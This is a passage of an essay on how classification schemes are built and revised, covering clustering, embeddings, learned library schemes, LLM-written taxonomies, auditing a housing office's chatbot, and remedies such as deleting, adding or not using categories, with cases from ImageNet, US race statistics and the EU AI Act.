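Bowker and Star mostly studied forms and codebooks, which make people choose from fixed options. Newer systems often work without fixed options. A program can sort customers into groups by what they buy, leave the groups unnamed and redraw them every night. *The return of the social* (2020), a study of data analysts in Israel, describes the view that such sorting is "post-textual" and leaves language and social theory behind. A language model can also describe things in open text, such as a photograph that shows roses and tulips in one vase, which none of the tutorial's five folders could record. It can sort the same thousand letters by ten different schemes in an afternoon, whereas the committees that revised the list of diseases had to settle on one list for about ten years.

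The best of these arguments is that an office can now easily re-sort its letters when someone needs a distinction that the old scheme ignored, provided it has stored the letters themselves and not only their categories. This was rarely practical with paper records.

Still, no one will re-sort the letters until someone notices that a distinction is missing, and until then the office acts on the results it has. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that machine learning classifies people and things, as bureaucracy did, but in a very different way.

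Bowker returned to the subject with the Danish media researcher Anja Bechmann in *Unsupervised by any other name* (Bechmann and Bowker, 2019). "Unsupervised" usually means learning from data without labels. Bechmann and Bowker object to the rhetoric that machine learning is highly autonomous. They want researchers to go through the whole process and identify where people produce knowledge in work that seems to run by itself. This includes choosing the data, the features, the number of groups and the names.

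### Embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a picture. A program trained on a great deal of text produces the lists in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_nb_n) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If "pruning roses" is (3, 4) and "cutting back roses" is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "filing a tax return" is (4, −3), its cosine similarity with "pruning roses" is 0. None of the numbers has to stand for anything a person could name.

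Clustering groups items that are close together. In *Data Vision*, Passi and Jackson (2020) describe how an instructor introduced clustering to about 80 graduate students. He showed them a picture of dots and asked how many clusters they saw. Most said three. He replied that he didn't know how many there were, because he hadn't told them what made two dots similar, and they had all assumed it was distance on the page. He then showed them other ways to divide the same dots into two or three groups.

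The class then learned a method that starts with every dot as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the clusters whose nearest members are closest. Eight dots became four clusters, then two, then one, so anyone who wants groups has to decide when to stop merging.

Even the units of measurement can change the result. Suppose a gardener measures two daisies with flowers 2 cm wide and two tulips with flowers 8 cm wide. One plant of each kind is 15 cm tall and the other is 45 cm. With every measurement in centimetres, the two short plants are 6 units apart and the two daisies are 30 units apart, so the program groups short plants with short and tall with tall. If the gardener keeps the widths in centimetres but enters the heights in metres, the daisies are only 0.3 units apart, and the program separates daisies from tulips.

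The statistician Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that no single definition of a true cluster suits every purpose. Some researchers want to discover a division that exists in the world, while others only want to split a market or a database into convenient parts. Even real divisions need not appear as clusters. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey so similarly that a program grouping the answers would not separate them. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) adds that a clustering that differs from the accepted classification may be more scientifically interesting than one that reproduces it.

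This doesn't make clusters arbitrary. Hennig thinks the world outside our control seems to force some distinctions on us. If the dots formed two tight clumps far apart, almost any method would find them. Researchers should say what kind of group they are looking for, so that others can judge whether they found it.

### Four choices that bring categories back

People usually choose the data before a program looks for categories in it. Passi and Jackson also attended workshops where humanities students learned to analyse texts by computer. The group chose English Gothic novels because a complete digital set seemed easy to get, though only one student studied them. "The allure of the available," the convener remarked, "is a powerful thing." They then had to decide which novels counted as Gothic, so they asked a library curator to choose, and ended up with 131. A program could look for clusters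 in these files without labels, but the curator's judgement of what is Gothic would already have determined which books it could group.

The next choice is which features of the data to compare. The students wanted to extract everything the characters say, so they wrote a script that split each novel at its quotation marks. One novel had no quotations, and the single mark the script found in it was a scanning error. Other authors marked speech with a row of dashes, but some used dashes for unfinished sentences, so the students decided to count only quotation marks. If someone later clustered the novels by amount of dialogue, novels with speech marked by dashes would be grouped with novels that have no dialogue.

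A study of Danish Facebook users shows how much the choice of features can matter. Bechmann and Nielbo (2018), in *Are We Exposed to the Same "News" in the News Feed?*, compared 14 days of feeds from 1,000 people to find out how many were in a filter bubble, meaning that their feeds had little in common with other people's. Fewer than 10 per cent were in a bubble when the feeds were compared by their links, but 27.8 per cent were when they were compared by the meaning of their text. Bruns (2018), in *Filter Bubbles on Danish Facebook?*, reports from a conference talk on the project that the two groups had only limited overlap, and that the link figure changed with the threshold for a bubble.

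A threshold of this kind serves much the same purpose as the number of clusters, which many programs require the user to set in advance. *A Computational Theory and Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Clustering* (2023) questions whether such programs are really unsupervised, since users rely on their experience of the subject to choose the settings.

Finally, somebody usually names the clusters. According to *The return of the social*, the Israeli analysts assigned labels to clusters arbitrarily, and the names reflected the analysts' surroundings and values as well as the data. A company can partly check how arbitrary a name is. If it calls a cluster "new parents", for example, it can ask a sample of the people in it whether they have a baby.

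Names for topics in text are harder to check. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and researchers often name each set from its top five to ten words. *Words Alone*, an article about such models in the humanities, shows that this can mislead them. *Topic models do not model topics* warns that people readily see patterns in random sets and prefer patterns that match what they already believe. Researchers could guard against this by mixing random sets of words with the real ones. If they name the random sets just as confidently, there is little reason to trust their names for the real ones.

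### A library scheme learned from 10,000 papers

A recent attempt to replace librarians' categories with learned ones involved all four choices. Awad (2026), in *General Classification for Digital Knowledge*, wrote a program that arranges works into a tree of classes, like the Dewey system, but by calculation. The data were 10,000 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their papers. The features were embeddings of each title and abstract, which the program used to link each paper to its most similar neighbours. It then looked for a tree with a low value of

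J = D + 0.005N

Here N estimates the effort of browsing from the top of the tree down to a paper, and D measures how far apart similar papers are:

D = (1 / nW) Σ w_ij s_ij

For each linked pair of papers i and j, w_ij is their similarity and s_ij is the number of papers in the smallest class that contains both. W is the sum of all the similarities, and n is the number of papers in the collection. If the smallest class containing each linked pair had 100 papers, D would be 0.01. If it were the whole collection, D would be 1.

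The result had 110 classes. Awad acknowledges choosing the weight of 0.005 and the limit of four levels. Under other settings, the same papers produced 33 classes or 330. The tree begins with two classes, "Computing, AI and engineering" and "Mathematics and physical sciences". Awad explains that D favours a two-way split near the top, so the division partly reflects the formula. Awad also writes that no language model was used and calls the labels hand-written, but an AI coding assistant wrote them.

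The scheme did well on the kind of papers it was built from. Awad fitted a version to 80 per cent of the papers and used it to classify the rest. Its D for those remaining papers was 0.17, compared with 0.34 for arXiv's categories. Awad had used the same embedding to form the classes, classify the papers and calculate the similarities for the score, which gave the scheme an advantage. But it still did better than arXiv's categories when Awad scored it with two other embeddings.

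Awad then tested two methods on 500 library books. The first matched words in the titles with each class's typical vocabulary and placed only 43 books. The second used embeddings to put each book in the nearest class, and it placed all 500 because there is always a nearest class. Most went first to "Image generation and editing", which happened to be the closest to short book titles. After 45 books, the program split off a new class labelled "Harry / potter / adventures". This class remains a subdivision of image editing because existing codes never change under the scheme.

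The word-matching classifier could not place 457 books, which clearly showed that the scheme did not cover them. Filing by embedding removed that evidence without adding a class for novels or history at a sensible place in the tree. The problem did not show in the score, D, either. For the 500 books, D was 0.44, better than the 0.71 for the Library of Congress numbers that librarians had assigned. D depends only on which books are together, not on what their class is called, and it does not directly penalise putting unrelated books together. Awad does not count this result as a win over the librarians. On a larger set of 3,000 books, with a score that also penalised false neighbours, the learned scheme's lead depended on the settings, and under one version the scheme was behind in six of nine comparisons.

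A scheme fitted to scientific papers was bound to work poorly on novels, and Awad argues only that the method would work on other collections. But the learned scheme still favoured the subjects of the papers someone had selected, even though the embedding had no list of subjects.

### Taxonomies written by language models

Language models can also write categories in ordinary words. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) took eight taxonomies of things such as coding errors and bug reports, which software researchers had made by hand. They gave the same material to two automatic methods, each run with five language models. TnT-LLM has the model summarise every item, then write and revise categories. CLIMB first clusters the items by their embeddings, then has the model name the clusters and group them under broader headings.

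Three language models rated the taxonomies from 1 to 5 on criteria such as clarity and overlap. The researchers had first checked that these models agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On average, TnT-LLM's taxonomies scored 0.02 higher than the human ones, and CLIMB's scored 0.97 lower. People spent 328 hours on two of the taxonomies, while TnT-LLM took about 2.3 hours and CLIMB under six minutes, though these times exclude sorting the items into the finished categories.

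This is a good result, but the models had more than the data to work from. Each prompt described the data and the purpose of the taxonomy, and gave the number of levels, top headings and lowest-level categories in the human version. This made the comparison fair, but it also gave the models answers to some questions that the original researchers had to work out, such as how finely to divide coding errors.

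The models did not always keep to the numbers. For a taxonomy of problems in quantum software, the researchers had used 92 categories, while TnT-LLM produced 307 on average and CLIMB 83. Nakashima and colleagues also measured how many of the human categories had a close counterpart in the generated list, and TnT-LLM scored 0.96 out of 1 for this taxonomy. But the measure does not penalise extra categories, and a list three times as long has more chances of a match.

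Extra or overlapping categories are hard for people or programs to apply consistently. In one example, a software build failed because a connection timed out. All three models acting as annotators chose "Timeout Issues" from the human taxonomy and a similar category from TnT-LLM's. With CLIMB's taxonomy, they split between "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness". Agreement among language models is only partial evidence that people would agree, since the models may have similar tendencies.

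Resemblance to the human taxonomy is also an imperfect measure of success because, as Nakashima and colleagues point out, different categories could offer insights that the human researchers missed. In any case, the output was a written list of categories, which anyone can examine as they would a committee's list.

### Where to look in a chatbot

When a chatbot has no fixed list of labels, its categories are in the material and instructions around it. In an invented example, a housing office uses a chatbot to read tenants' letters. The table shows where an investigator could look for these categories and what they might find.

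| Place | What to ask for | What it might do in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on training data | The rules for removing pages | A filter for "offensive" pages removes many angry complaints, so the model has learned from few of them |
| Rating guidelines | The instructions for judging answers during training | Raters reward "neutral" wording, so the chatbot calls a threat a disagreement |
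| Prompts | The full instructions, including those users cannot read | The office asks for "the maintenance issue", so a letter about a violent neighbour becomes a letter about a broken lock |
| Options in a form | The permitted values and the default | The chatbot has to choose repairs, rent, neighbours or other |
| Names of clusters | Who wrote them, and after reading which letters | A manager names one group "frequent complainers" |

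The office controls its own prompts, forms and cluster names, and can publish them. Training filters and rating guidelines usually belong to the company that made the model, which may keep them secret. If it does, outsiders have to infer the categories from the model's behaviour, such as when it declines to guess someone's race but will guess their profession.

### Open text against a forced list

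Having the model process the same items with and without a list is a practical way to find out what the list leaves out. The following procedure would work for the housing office.

1. Draw a random sample of letters and keep the originals.
2. Ask the model to say in a sentence or two what each letter is about, without mentioning the office's list.
3. In a separate session, so that the descriptions can't influence the choice, ask it to pick one category for each letter.
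4. Repeat both requests to find out how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Have people who deal with tenants group the open descriptions, and count where each group went under the forced list.
6. Check the letters themselves wherever the two results disagree about something that matters.

The figures in the next table are made up to illustrate what such a test could find in 200 letters.

| Open description | Letters | Repairs | Rent | Neighbours | Other |
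|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or broken heating | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp that is making someone ill | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cannot pay the rent | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong charge | 20 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Noise | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Threats or violence | 16 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 91 | 67 | 33 | 9 |

A manager who had only the totals would know that 33 letters concerned neighbours, but not that 16 tenants had reported threats or violence. Their letters are spread across three columns, with only four under "other", so auditing that residual category would miss most of them.

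Open descriptions can also lose information that a form would record. Suppose the form has a field for whether children live in the home, and the model finds this stated in 60 letters. Its open descriptions of the same letters might mention children in only 25 cases, because the model wasn't asked about them. For anyone planning repairs to homes with small children, the form would be the better record. Open text has no fixed categories, but it favours whatever the model happens to include, which can vary from one letter to the next.

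The comparison also needs categories, since someone had to group 200 different sentences to produce the six descriptions in the first column. Pew Research Center had a similar problem when it used a topic model to sort Americans' written answers about what gives their lives meaning. Its researchers worried that the model would overestimate how many people had mentioned health, because people might also use the word "health" when writing about how much they cared for their families. If two people grouped the descriptions independently, comparing their groupings would at least show how much the result depended on who did it.

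The repeated requests matter for a similar reason. If two runs with the same forced list disagree on 12 letters, finding that the forced-list and open-text results also disagree on 12 letters is no evidence that the list caused the difference.

### What a model's answers don't show about its internal representations

The test compares answers, so it shows little about how the model represents the letters internally. A model may process letters about noise and letters about threats quite differently and still put both under "neighbours", because the form gives it no way to report the difference. An open description that mentions a threat also doesn't show that the threat affected anything else the model did, such as which letters it marked as urgent.

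For some models, researchers can record the numbers that the network computes for each letter and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from them. If the probe separates threats from noise in new letters, the numbers contain enough information to distinguish the two, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the numbers and check whether the model's answers change.

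But the labels "threat" and "noise" come from the researchers, so a probe can confirm only a distinction someone thought to look for. Clustering the internal numbers would avoid the labels, but the researchers would still have to choose the letters, the part of the network, the number of clusters and their names.

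## Changing a scheme: deleting, adding, keeping disagreement or not classifying

Someone who finds a fault in a set of categories still has to decide what to do about it, and the remedy may have its own faults. Bowker and Star learned this from nurses who tried to correct a record that left out most of their work.

### Nurses and the three design criteria

In *Classifying Nursing Work*, Bowker, Star and Spasser report that when a patient went home, hospitals destroyed the nurses' notes before any other records. Accountants often counted nursing as part of the price of the room. An administrator looking for savings would have found plenty of evidence of doctors' work but very little of nurses' work.

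Researchers at the University of Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification, which originally listed 336 things that nurses do, in 26 classes and six domains. "Cough enhancement", for example, covers ways of helping a patient breathe. Some entries, such as humour, are harder to bill for because nurses mostly joke with patients while doing something else. The list has since grown to 614 entries in 30 classes and seven domains, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing.

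Managers can also use a record of nurses' work to monitor the nurses. They might time each task, or give the parts that look unskilled to lower-paid staff. The Iowa team therefore described the work only down to the level of the intervention and left the smaller steps vague on purpose. Bowker and colleagues admire this compromise, but they describe the dangers only as risks and give no figures on how often managers used the list against nurses.

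The new list also devalued older knowledge. Its makers argued that nursing had no agreed body of science to preserve, and one critic, William Cody, accused them of excluding the theorists who had first given nursing its academic standing. Nurses at a hospital that tested the list complained that they had gone from experts to novices. Bowker and colleagues point out that such a change makes it hard to check whether anything vital was lost, because later records contain only what the new scheme has a place for.

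Bowker and Star draw three criteria for designers from their cases. Designers should recognise that classifying is a balancing act, in which some vagueness is worth protecting. They should keep voices retrievable, so that later users can find out who made the categories and who objected. They should also be sensitive to exclusions, especially to who decides what counts as "other". Bowker and Star add that making things visible is not always good, as the nursing case shows.

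The criteria help a designer notice what a change might cost, but they do not say which change to make.

### Deleting categories

Deleting a category makes most sense when the label can hurt people and nobody could apply it correctly. Many of ImageNet's categories for people were like this. When the team built the collection, it left out words that the dictionary marked as offensive, but many insults had no such mark. Ten years later, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all 2,832 categories for people in two stages.

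Twelve graduate students from four countries first flagged every category that was offensive or could offend if misapplied. They did not rate how offensive a word was, so "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" received the same "unsafe" label as sexual slurs. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on 20 test questions with obvious answers, and set the threshold at an average of 4.

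| Result of the review | Categories | Images | What the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Remove them |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | Advise against training on them |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | Keep them |

Only 6 per cent of the categories and 11 per cent of the images passed both stages. Even the 158 remaining categories may be too many, because the second stage measured how easily a word brings an image to mind, not whether a photograph can show what it means. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although a picture of a woman does not show who her parents are or whether they are alive. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", a kind of Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36.

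Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It correctly classified 63.8 per cent of the test images in categories that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent in the others. The correlation between accuracy and the ratings of how easy a category was to picture was 0.23, so the ratings account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy (0.23²). The classifier recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89 per cent of the time, partly because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people in a category can be identified by how they look.

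In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford objects to the review. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, quotes her as saying that the focus on hateful categories "is not wrong" but avoids questions about the larger system. In her view, even a harmless label such as "basketball player" comes with pictures full of assumptions about race, gender and ability. She also criticises the team for continuing to support the classification of people from photographs.

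She is right about the pictures, and Yang and colleagues say much the same. They found that the images labelled "mother" mostly show women holding children, and they ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". But the passages Brown quotes mention only the students' review. The second stage was meant to find non-visual categories. Crawford also criticises such categories, and "debtor" is one of her examples.

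Deleting a category also does not change copies that people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Deletion can destroy evidence too, so a team would do well to keep a restricted copy for researchers.

### Adding a category or allowing several answers

Adding a category is the natural remedy when people want to be counted and someone needs the number. The United States has tried this with its categories of race and ethnicity, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for all federal agencies. OMB's standard is meant to make the agencies' figures comparable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

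Since a revision in 1997, people have been able to choose more than one race. Multiracial people and their families had marched on Washington to demand this. Bowker and Star report that many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change and called it a "whitewash" that would hide distinctions on which policies depended.

In a hypothetical town, 100 people tick only "Black" and another 20 tick both "Black" and "White". A statistician could report 100 Black residents, or 120, or 100 and a separate group of 20. The choice affects how a court would judge whether the town's police force hires too few Black officers. In 2000 OMB told agencies that enforce civil rights law to count someone who ticked "White" and one minority race under the minority race. This met much of the objection, but for some purposes the government was again putting multiracial people in a single category.

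A further revision in 2024 merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one. The revision also added a box for "Middle Eastern or North African" and ended the rule that agencies must count people from these groups as white, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

When a form has no box for a group, even simple figures about that group can be very uncertain. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, gives estimates from 3.1 to 5.2 million for 2024, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry, race or other answers. If doctors recorded 1,000 cases of a disease in this group, the rate would be 32 per 100,000 people on the lowest estimate and 19 on the highest. A new box would give researchers the same count, though it would not settle who belongs to the group.

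Every extra box makes the results harder to publish and compare. If people can tick any of k boxes, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible answers. The five races of 1997 allowed 31, and the seven categories of 2024 allow 127. Most of these will describe so few people that agencies have to merge them. Changing the boxes can also make it look as if the population has changed. The League of Women Voters warned that the new rules will probably increase the number of people counted under "more than one race or ethnicity", and asked the Census Bureau to say so clearly.

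The most permissive version of this option lets people write whatever they like. *Provocations of Process in Critical Knowledge Organization Work* (Bullard, 2024) describes Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction website where writers can tag their stories in their own words. Volunteers spend hundreds of hours a week linking tags that mean the same thing. The site still needs categories, but people make them after writers have tagged their stories.

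The American revision may never take full effect. OMB (2024) gave agencies five years to comply and set up a committee to review the categories regularly. OMB (2025) confirmed under a new administration that the revision was still in force, but extended the final deadline by six months, to September 2029. In December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories.

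That month the Census Bureau proposed adding the new question to the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey. The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) notes that the Bureau's next notice left the question out without explanation. According to OMB (2026), agencies' plans for the change were originally due in September 2025 and are now due in March 2027.

### Keeping the disagreement

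Careful people sometimes apply reasonable categories differently. In an invented example, six of ten annotators call the message "Well done, genius" sarcastic, and all ten call a second message sarcastic. A majority vote would label both messages sarcastic and hide the disagreement about the first.

A data set can store all ten answers instead. A program can then learn from the share q of annotators who chose "sarcastic". If the program gives that label a probability p, a common measure of its error is

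−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

For the first message, q is 0.6, and the error is smallest when p is also 0.6. If only the majority's label were kept, q would be 1, and training would push the program towards certainty about a message its readers disagreed on.

The share does not show who disagreed. If the four annotators who took the message literally were the only four over 60, a developer might want to know that. Finding this out requires storing each answer with a code for the person who gave it.

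The third Learning With Disagreements contest, held in 2025, used data sets on paraphrase, irony, sarcasm and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers scored programs separately on how well they predicted the spread of annotators' answers and how well they predicted each annotator's answer. Opt-ICL, the overall winner, gave a language model examples of each annotator's other labels, and its makers found these examples crucial to its performance. They could not have used these examples if the data sets had kept only the majority's answers.

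Disagreement can also come from carelessness, and storing every answer preserves the careless ones. Giving annotators some items twice helps to distinguish careless answers from real opinions, since someone with a real opinion will usually repeat it. Estimating how common an opinion is also takes many annotators. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a message sarcastic, the share among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 96 annotators.

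Stored disagreement is useful only if someone looks at it. Zhengyou Zhang's classifier for the JAFFE facial expressions, for example, did not learn from the viewers' ratings. A website must also either remove a message or leave it up, even if 60 per cent of raters would remove it and the rest would not. Someone still has to set the threshold for removal, though keeping the disagreement lets different users set different ones.

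It is also hard to tell from the annotators' answers whether the list itself is right. For that, the disagreement has to reach the people who write the list. Bullard describes a 2023 report to the Library of Congress that recommended ending the Library's central control of subject headings. The report proposed an editorial board that would include members of the groups the headings describe. Its model was the Homosaurus, a vocabulary for LGBTQ+ subjects with its own editorial board.

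### Not classifying

A designer can also decide that nobody should apply a certain kind of label. The case for this is strongest when the label rests on a bad inference and could do serious harm if misused. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach to some uses of biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face).

Article 5 of the Act bans systems that use such data to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

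Under the ban, a shop may not use a camera to guess customers' religion from their faces and show them different advertisements. The ban does not cover a gym that uses a program to label its members male or female, because gender, like age, is not on the list, though other rules may cover it. It also does not cover programs that guess race from names, because a name is not biometric data. The Act makes exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is serious because a label can do more harm when the police use it than when a shop does.

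The main argument against refusing to classify is that nobody can measure discrimination between groups without knowing who is in them. Suppose a letting agency's program accepts 80 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another group of the same size. An auditor without group labels can calculate only the overall acceptance rate of 60 per cent, which would be the same if the program accepted 60 per cent of each group.

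Guessing the groups is a poor substitute. If the auditor works from names and gets 20 per cent of each group wrong, the acceptance rates come out as 72 and 48 per cent, and the measured gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. The programs that guessed North Carolina voters' race from their names similarly shrank the measured gap in party registration.

This argument is now central to a dispute over the American census. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions in the 2030 count. The Bureau argues that the census exists to divide seats in Congress among the states, that race is irrelevant to this, and that the process should be "colorblind". The census has collected data on race since 1790, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026).

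Opponents say that many people depend on the figures. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, uses them to investigate and win voting rights cases. Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026) summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's argument that birth, death and disease rates would become less reliable, because statisticians calculate them using census population figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that other cuts to demographic data could follow.

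The proposal would leave questions about race in the American Community Survey. But a census consultant told Axios that this survey is not meant to count the population and relies on the census as a benchmark.

There is a better argument for leaving race out than the one about Congress. A government that collects labels for a good purpose cannot stop later governments from using them for a bad one. South African officials, for example, used the 1951 census when they assigned people's racial labels under apartheid. Asking about race also helps to keep the categories in use, as Bowker and Star's idea of convergence suggests. Someone who finds these dangers serious can accept that discrimination will be harder to prove and still favour leaving race out.

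The risks of asking people their race depend on what happens to the answers. A total for a city is much less dangerous than a record of each person's name and race, and a court needs only totals to judge whether a voting map is unfair. A law could forbid officials to use the answers in decisions about individuals, though a later parliament could repeal it. Deleting the question, by contrast, would remove the protection that the figures give now.

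The dispute over the census is less relevant to the European ban, because people can state their own race in a survey without any program guessing it from their faces. The ban's exception for labelling data sets also allows developers to check whether a collection includes enough people from each group. Yang and colleagues made a similar check on ImageNet. After cutting its categories for people, they had workers label gender, skin colour and age in the remaining pictures to find out which groups were missing. They decided not to release these labels, and planned a website that would use them to select a more balanced set of pictures without showing the labels themselves.

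The Census Bureau has not yet made a final decision. It had received 149,928 comments when the consultation closed on 2 November, according to the campaign Hands Off Our Census (2026). It must send Congress the topics of the 2030 census by 1 April 2027.

### Brown on whether Crawford thinks repair is possible

Each of these remedies assumes that a scheme can get better. Brown asks whether Crawford believes this and finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter on classification.

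1. Better categories, with enough money and care, would remove the distortions.
2. The distortions come from language, law and history, so society has to change before the categories can.
3. Things can be sorted fairly, but people are ends in themselves, so a designer should either leave them out or classify them in a way that respects this.
4. Drawing categories always exercises power, however many categories there are.
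5. Turning anything into data takes it out of its context and reduces its qualities to quantities, and more data would not help.

The first three treat the distortions as fixable and the last two do not. Brown concludes that Crawford wavers but defends the argument from power most emphatically. Brown also notices that Crawford asks who gets to choose the categories. If it matters who chooses, some choices must be better than others, even if all of them involve power.

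Brown's reading of Crawford is convincing, but the division into fixable and unfixable depends on a demanding standard, that a fix must make categories match reality fairly and neutrally. Categories can be improved without meeting that standard, just as a sailor can replace a bad map with a better one even though every flat map distorts the globe. The argument from power, like the general claim that every category silences someone, applies equally to the list with the slurs and the list without them, so it is not a reason to keep the slurs or to remove them.

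Bowker and Star would not count as optimists under Brown's test, since they write that no classification can reflect the social or natural world fully accurately. Yet they want scholars to help build infrastructure "as not only critics but also designers", and they ask for classifications that people can rearrange when they learn something new. They think particular distortions can be repaired, although some distortion will always remain. Crawford may hold a similar view. Brown notes that Crawford's chapter ends with a strategy based on Bowker and Star's book, and Crawford co-edited Ciston's practical guide to data sets (2025), though an editor need not agree with everything in a guide.

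### Documenting the choices

Ciston's guide says that there is "no ideal dataset". For work with existing ones, it advises developers to involve the people whom the data affects, ask critical questions at each stage, and be ready to pause or stop a project. It also recommends datasheets, an idea from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet explains why and how someone collected a data set, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

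For a label set, a useful datasheet would also give the reasons for each category and the objections to it. The Homosaurus does a little of this. In 2022 its editors reversed the word order in 85 terms, so that "LGBTQ+ Afro-Canadian people" became "Afro-Canadian LGBTQ+ people". A note beside the terms explains why, so someone who disagrees with the change can at least dispute the reason.

In a small experiment, Karen Boyd (2021) gave machine-learning engineers a problematic set of training data and found that a datasheet helped them notice and understand the ethical issues. But noticing a problem is easier than giving up a data set, and engineers at work have deadlines that those in an experiment don't.

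Outside experiments, many makers of data sets leave the forms unfinished. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 descriptions of data sets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded data sets, 86 per cent had every suggested section, compared with 7.9 per cent of those nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may document data sets more carefully when they are already popular, so the figures do not show that documentation changed anyone's behaviour.

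People can also overlook existing documentation, as happened with JAFFE's readme file. A better test of datasheets would be to follow teams after they read one and record whether they changed a label, chose other data or dropped the project.

### Which conditions favour which option

The choice depends mostly on who needs the distinction and whether anyone can apply it correctly.

| Option | Conditions that favour it | What to check first |
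|---|---|---|
| Delete | The available evidence cannot support the label, and nobody it describes needs the count | Where the existing cases will go, and who has copies |
| Add, or allow several answers | People need different treatment or want to be counted, and there are enough cases to report | How to compare new figures with old ones |
| Keep the disagreement | Careful annotators differ, and different users can act on the answers differently | Whether annotators repeat their own answers |
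| Do not classify | The label has no proper role in the decision, and misuse would be serious and hard to prevent | Whether anyone will still be able to detect discrimination |

The housing office that sorts tenants' letters may need to do all four. It should add a category for threats and violence, because those tenants need help quickly and their letters are now scattered across other categories. It can delete "frequent complainers", because who gets that label depends as much on the manager's patience as on the tenant. If staff disagree about whether a letter contains a threat, the office should keep both answers and have someone phone the tenant. It has no reason to let a program guess tenants' race from their photographs. But if tenants suspect that some groups wait longer for repairs, the office will need to ask people their race, explain why, and keep the answers from the staff who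 schedule repairs.
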